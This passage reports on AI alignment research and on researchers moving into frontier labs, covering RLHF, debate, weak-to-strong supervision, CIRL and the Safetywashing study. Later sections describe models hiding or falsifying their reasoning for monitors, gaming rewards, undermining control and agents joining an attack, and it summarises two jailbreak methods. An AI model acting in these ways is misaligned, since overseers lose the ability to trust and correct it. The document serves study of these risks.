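RLHF depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. People can judge a backflip, but if a model writes a proof or a large program that the rater can't check, it can earn reward for work that only looks right. Christiano was already working on this problem at OpenAI, where he led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. In one proposal from 2018, AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person who couldn't answer the question alone can judge which is right. Another proposal trains a model on answers that a person puts together with help from several copies of a weaker model.

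Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", which he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, examines how to get a model to report the information it has when a human observer would believe something different. For example, if someone steals a diamond and tampers with the security camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, a model trained on human judgements may learn to report what the camera shows, even if it has information that the diamond is gone.

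Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's profile *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. He has since returned to ARC as executive director. His website describes ARC's work as white-box analysis of neural networks, which means studying their internal workings instead of only their outputs.

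On September 9, 2026, he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) listed him as a member of both boards. He remains a part-time adviser at CAISI, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) still listed him as a Foundation board member on November 12.

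In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these estimates are subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He is concerned partly because labs use RL to train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

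### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

Collin Burns, the Berkeley doctoral student who left for OpenAI in 2023, worked on the same problem experimentally. At Berkeley, he, Haotian Ye and professors Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. Their method searches for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, and it doesn't need humans to label which is true.

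In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had a small model supervise a large one, as an analogy to people supervising superhuman AI, because nobody had a superhuman model to test. They trained a model at about the level of GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the wrong ones. If GPT-4 had simply copied the smaller model, it would have performed no better.

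GPT-4 did better than that. With an extra training term that rewarded confidence in its own answers when it disagreed with the teacher, it performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The method recovered much less of GPT-4's ability on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the task reward models are trained to do. The team took this to suggest that RLHF might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

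The analogy is imperfect because GPT-2's mistakes may be harder to imitate than human ones, which are common in a language model's training data. A future model might therefore copy its human supervisors' errors more closely than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's.

In an April 2026 study, AI agents that proposed ideas and ran their own experiments on the problem outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

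Burns later moved to Anthropic and nearly followed Christiano into government. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (April 2026) that the Commerce Department had picked Burns to lead CAISI but gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process.

### Google DeepMind's safety plan

Rohin Shah, who did a doctorate at CHAI, and Anca Dragan, the Berkeley professor, are the first and last authors of Google DeepMind's most detailed public plan for technical safety. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the ways AI could cause severe harm into four areas:

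- **Misuse:** a user asks for something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack on infrastructure.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, such as giving a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, and no single one of them could have prevented it.

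The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and they think structural risks need new norms and institutions that a developer can't supply by itself.

They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, which is close to Christiano's aim with debate. The second is to assume that this training has failed and treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They warn against training a model to satisfy the monitor, since it might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

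In the plan, Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't jump suddenly, so developers can find flaws in their methods before the stakes get too high. Christiano's warning of very rapid progress once AI automates AI research gives reason to doubt that assumption, although Shah and colleagues allow for fast progress as long as it comes in steps. They leave new risks from superintelligence for later work.

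### Achiam and Carlini

Joshua Achiam's contribution was partly organisational. He studied safe exploration under Abbeel, the problem of keeping an RL agent from doing anything disastrous while it learns. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, and in September 2024 he became head of its new Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote the company's stated mission of making sure artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

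OpenAI closed the team in February 2026. Its seven employees moved to other teams, and Achiam became "chief futurist", Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, he no longer had the power to review new products before launch. In July he announced he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. He gave no specific reason and said people could now pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab.

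His exit was one of several. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and co-authored InstructGPT.

Nicholas Carlini, who has a Berkeley doctorate in computer security and moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, studies attacks on machine learning systems. He became known for showing that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier get an image wrong, and for breaking the defences that other researchers proposed. He has also shown that language models can reproduce passages memorised from their training data. In 2018 he, Christiano and others proposed a contest in which attackers could use any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle to fool a classifier, not just a slightly altered one. Developers can use this kind of work to find out which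 of their protections would fail against a determined attacker, but it doesn't make a model aligned.

### Did the labs adopt Berkeley's own theory of alignment?

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan at Berkeley proposed a more ambitious approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In CIRL, a person and a robot play a game in which both get the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each goal the person might have and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. The person has a reason to teach the robot, perhaps by doing a task slowly or exaggerating the important part.

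The robot's uncertainty matters for safety because it gives the robot a reason to check with its owner before acting. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an action is worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Checking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will stop the robot in the bad case. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by checking. The same four researchers used this reasoning to argue that a robot unsure of its goal has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The argument assumes that the owner judges well, and it weakens as the robot becomes more confident, even if that confidence is misplaced.

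Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that RLHF could count as a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. But RLHF leaves out most of what was distinctive about CIRL, in which the system is uncertain about what the person wants and has an incentive to find out. In RLHF, the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score and has no such incentive. The 2017 system did train several reward models and use their disagreements to choose which clips to show people, but it averaged their scores to train the policy. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from its starting model limits the damage from a wrong reward model, but doesn't make the policy account for uncertainty about the reward. Shah and colleagues mention uncertainty estimation, but as one of several techniques that could strengthen their main defences.

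So the labs hired people who knew CIRL, including two of the four who proposed it, and use the general idea of learning a goal from human behaviour. Russell had already worked on that idea with Andrew Ng in 2000, and researchers outside Berkeley had developed ways to learn from preferences. None of the methods described here trains a frontier model to remain uncertain about its goal in the way CIRL proposes, though the labs may have tried something closer without publishing it.

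### Outside the labs

Of the other two CIRL researchers, Russell stayed at Berkeley and Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Steinhardt, who worked with Burns on finding knowledge inside models, remained a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Adam Gleave, another CHAI PhD, co-founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

Dan Hendrycks, who also has a Berkeley doctorate, runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on research and policy. In June 2026 it set up an institute in Washington to connect AI developers with national security officials, and the center's new president, Devin Kim, came from the frontier lab xAI, according to its announcement, *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president* (2026).

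## Did the move into the labs help safety, capabilities or both?

RLHF is the best test case, because Christiano developed it at OpenAI to improve safety and OpenAI then used it to make ChatGPT. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which he posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Several readers disagreed with him at length.

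### Christiano's defence of RLHF

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. He worried about the limits of human judgement, and that a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. But his preferred fixes, such as debate, also train a model on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper flaws. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start on the harder problems.

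He saw other benefits too. Researchers can study the failures of a working system instead of arguing about them, and they learn how to turn ideas into software. He thought an alignment field that avoided anything commercially useful would be bad at building things when it mattered.

As for the downside, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten.

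He also doubted that holding back would have gained much time. He thought that if chatbots had stayed clumsy, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then rushed to invest once they saw what the models could do.

### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought ChatGPT's success had already refuted this. In the comments, he argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots by stopping them from constantly saying controversial things. He said ChatGPT had then set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of it.

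Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. ChatGPT was easy to use and built for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT, would probably have made people notice anyway.

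Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effect. Habryka estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total, and Christiano was happy to accept that estimate. But Habryka thought this money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence than most AI spending does, and that there was a small chance the race would matter enormously.

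| Who | What sped up AI | Powerful AI comes sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, its share of Habryka's range is four to eight weeks. These are all guesses, and neither of them claimed otherwise. Habryka also worried about the number of companies in the race, which the table leaves out. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing labs and would make regulation harder.

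### How soon would someone else have done it?

Christiano's main candidate was Schulman, whose focus on RL and language models meant he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped the project if someone had convinced him it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted that.

Habryka wanted to see RLHF at a lab with no ties to Christiano's group. Anthropic used RLHF, but former OpenAI staff had founded the company. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but one of the paper's senior authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. So most of the early adopters had ties to the same few people. This supports Habryka, though it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to adopt RLHF once chatbots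 were worth billions.

A cleaner test would train one copy of a model with RLHF and another by imitation. OpenAI came close with two versions of GPT-3.5. It trained the older one to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and the newer one with PPO and a reward model. Commenters who had used both disagreed about how much better the newer one was. OpenAI may also have trained them on different data. Because both versions relied on human ratings, the comparison is better evidence about the RL step than about human feedback in general.

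In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, became notorious for its aggressive replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that imitation couldn't produce a product worth selling. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF. But a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a lot about its worst answers, and RLHF may improve those more than typical ones.

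One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have built it anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research matters by making things happen sooner or differently. That seems right, but then the benefit depends on what safety researchers did with their head start. Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and that he was off by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought a better argument against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all.

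RLHF probably helped both safety and capabilities. It more likely sped up AI progress by weeks than by years, but it also helped safety less, or at least later, than Christiano had hoped.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is the senior author of *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which used data to try to separate safety from capabilities. The paper tested whether scores on safety benchmarks go up simply because models become more capable. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety, which the team calls safetywashing.

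They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, in areas such as maths, medicine and common sense, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71 percent of the variation in the scores.

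Next, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capabilities ranking. The correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if they are reversed. They flipped some scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
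| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers people prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
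| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capabilities tests correlate with each other at 67.5 percent on average, so TruthfulQA resembles another capabilities test. The team concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely track capabilities. Hendrycks was partly criticising his own work, since he had helped create ETHICS at Berkeley. The negative correlations are more worrying in practice, because more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

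MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what RLHF trains for, so Ren and colleagues have reason to be suspicious when a lab calls higher scores on them alignment. But we can't infer the effect of one piece of research from a correlation across finished models, because the models differ in size, data and training. InstructGPT's training, for example, let it follow instructions better than a much larger model.

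The team's results on the Brier score, a measure of how good a model's probabilities are, support the same point. Across language models, the score has a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, yet it can be a fair way to compare two training methods on the same model. The team still prefers benchmarks that separate safety from capabilities by design, because researchers in other areas have gradually moved away from careful comparisons. They acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. None of this work measures investment or competition, which were Habryka's main concerns.

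They also criticise "safety by association", the habit of treating research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. This mistake would be easy to make with Berkeley's alumni in the labs.

### From jailbreaks to the maths olympiad

People also move between safety and capabilities. As a Berkeley doctoral student, Alexander Wei studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. In 2023 he and the Berkeley professors Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt offered two explanations for why jailbreaks work. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, so it may comply with a harmful request if told to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes. Safety training also doesn't cover everything a model can do, so the model may answer a harmful request written in code. They argued that making models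 bigger wouldn't solve this by itself, and that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model.

Wei then joined OpenAI and in July 2025 announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Wei stressed that the approach wasn't specific to maths. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that he had worked with Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, and that the three wanted a model that could think for hours. In about a year, models had gone from reasoning about maths for about six seconds to around a hundred minutes, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's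 IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

This was capabilities work by someone whose best-known Berkeley research was on safety. Schulman moved from capabilities to safety when he left OpenAI to work on alignment at Anthropic. Two careers can't show which move is more common, but they are a good reason not to assume that everyone with a safety thesis who joins a lab helps safety.

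### Should safety researchers work at the labs?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks researchers who put safety first should leave the labs. He addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each American company's belief that it must win because only it would deploy the technology morally. Bengio also admits that he played down the risks for years so he could keep doing research he loved.

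Bengio has an interest in the answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and wants people from the labs to join this kind of work. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, so people who leave the labs have somewhere to go. Joe Benton instead left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety.

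Many people still at the labs are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models that are hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors, according to the sources. Some insiders think the companies should stop training new models, and several fear that executives will put profit first. The sources are mostly anonymous, but a researcher, Marks, had already said in Fortune (2026) that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are.

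Mills' sources also blame reinforcement learning, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards. The training they describe mostly rewards models for passing tests rather than for pleasing human raters, so it isn't a simple consequence of Christiano's RLHF.

The best argument for staying is that the dangerous models are inside the labs. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its staff used a model called "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outside researcher can't study a model like that unless the company allows it. Companies are now debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use only, which would limit outside research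 further.

Waiting until a model is released may also be too late. Unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. It said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. People outside the company have little chance of influencing that kind of decision.

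There are signs that internal findings can affect releases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it might pose critical cybersecurity risks. But the model was out by early September, so the delay looks short. We also can't tell whether the safety staff made the difference or executives would have slowed down anyway. Like the argument over RLHF, the argument for staying depends on who would do the job instead and how differently they would do it, which we don't know.

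Among Berkeley's alumni, Christiano has made the clearest recent case for working with a lab. The OpenAI safety committee he joined in September has the final say on releasing new models, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. Christiano argued that developers can do a lot without waiting for governments, including slowing down and sharing evidence about risk, and he asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they can verify. His position is unusual because he still runs ARC, which gives him more independence than the lab employees Bengio wants to quit.

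Among other Berkeley researchers, Dragan went to Google DeepMind for its resources, while Achiam left OpenAI saying that people could now pursue its mission elsewhere. Stuart Russell has focused on what the companies should be allowed to build. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, backing a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.
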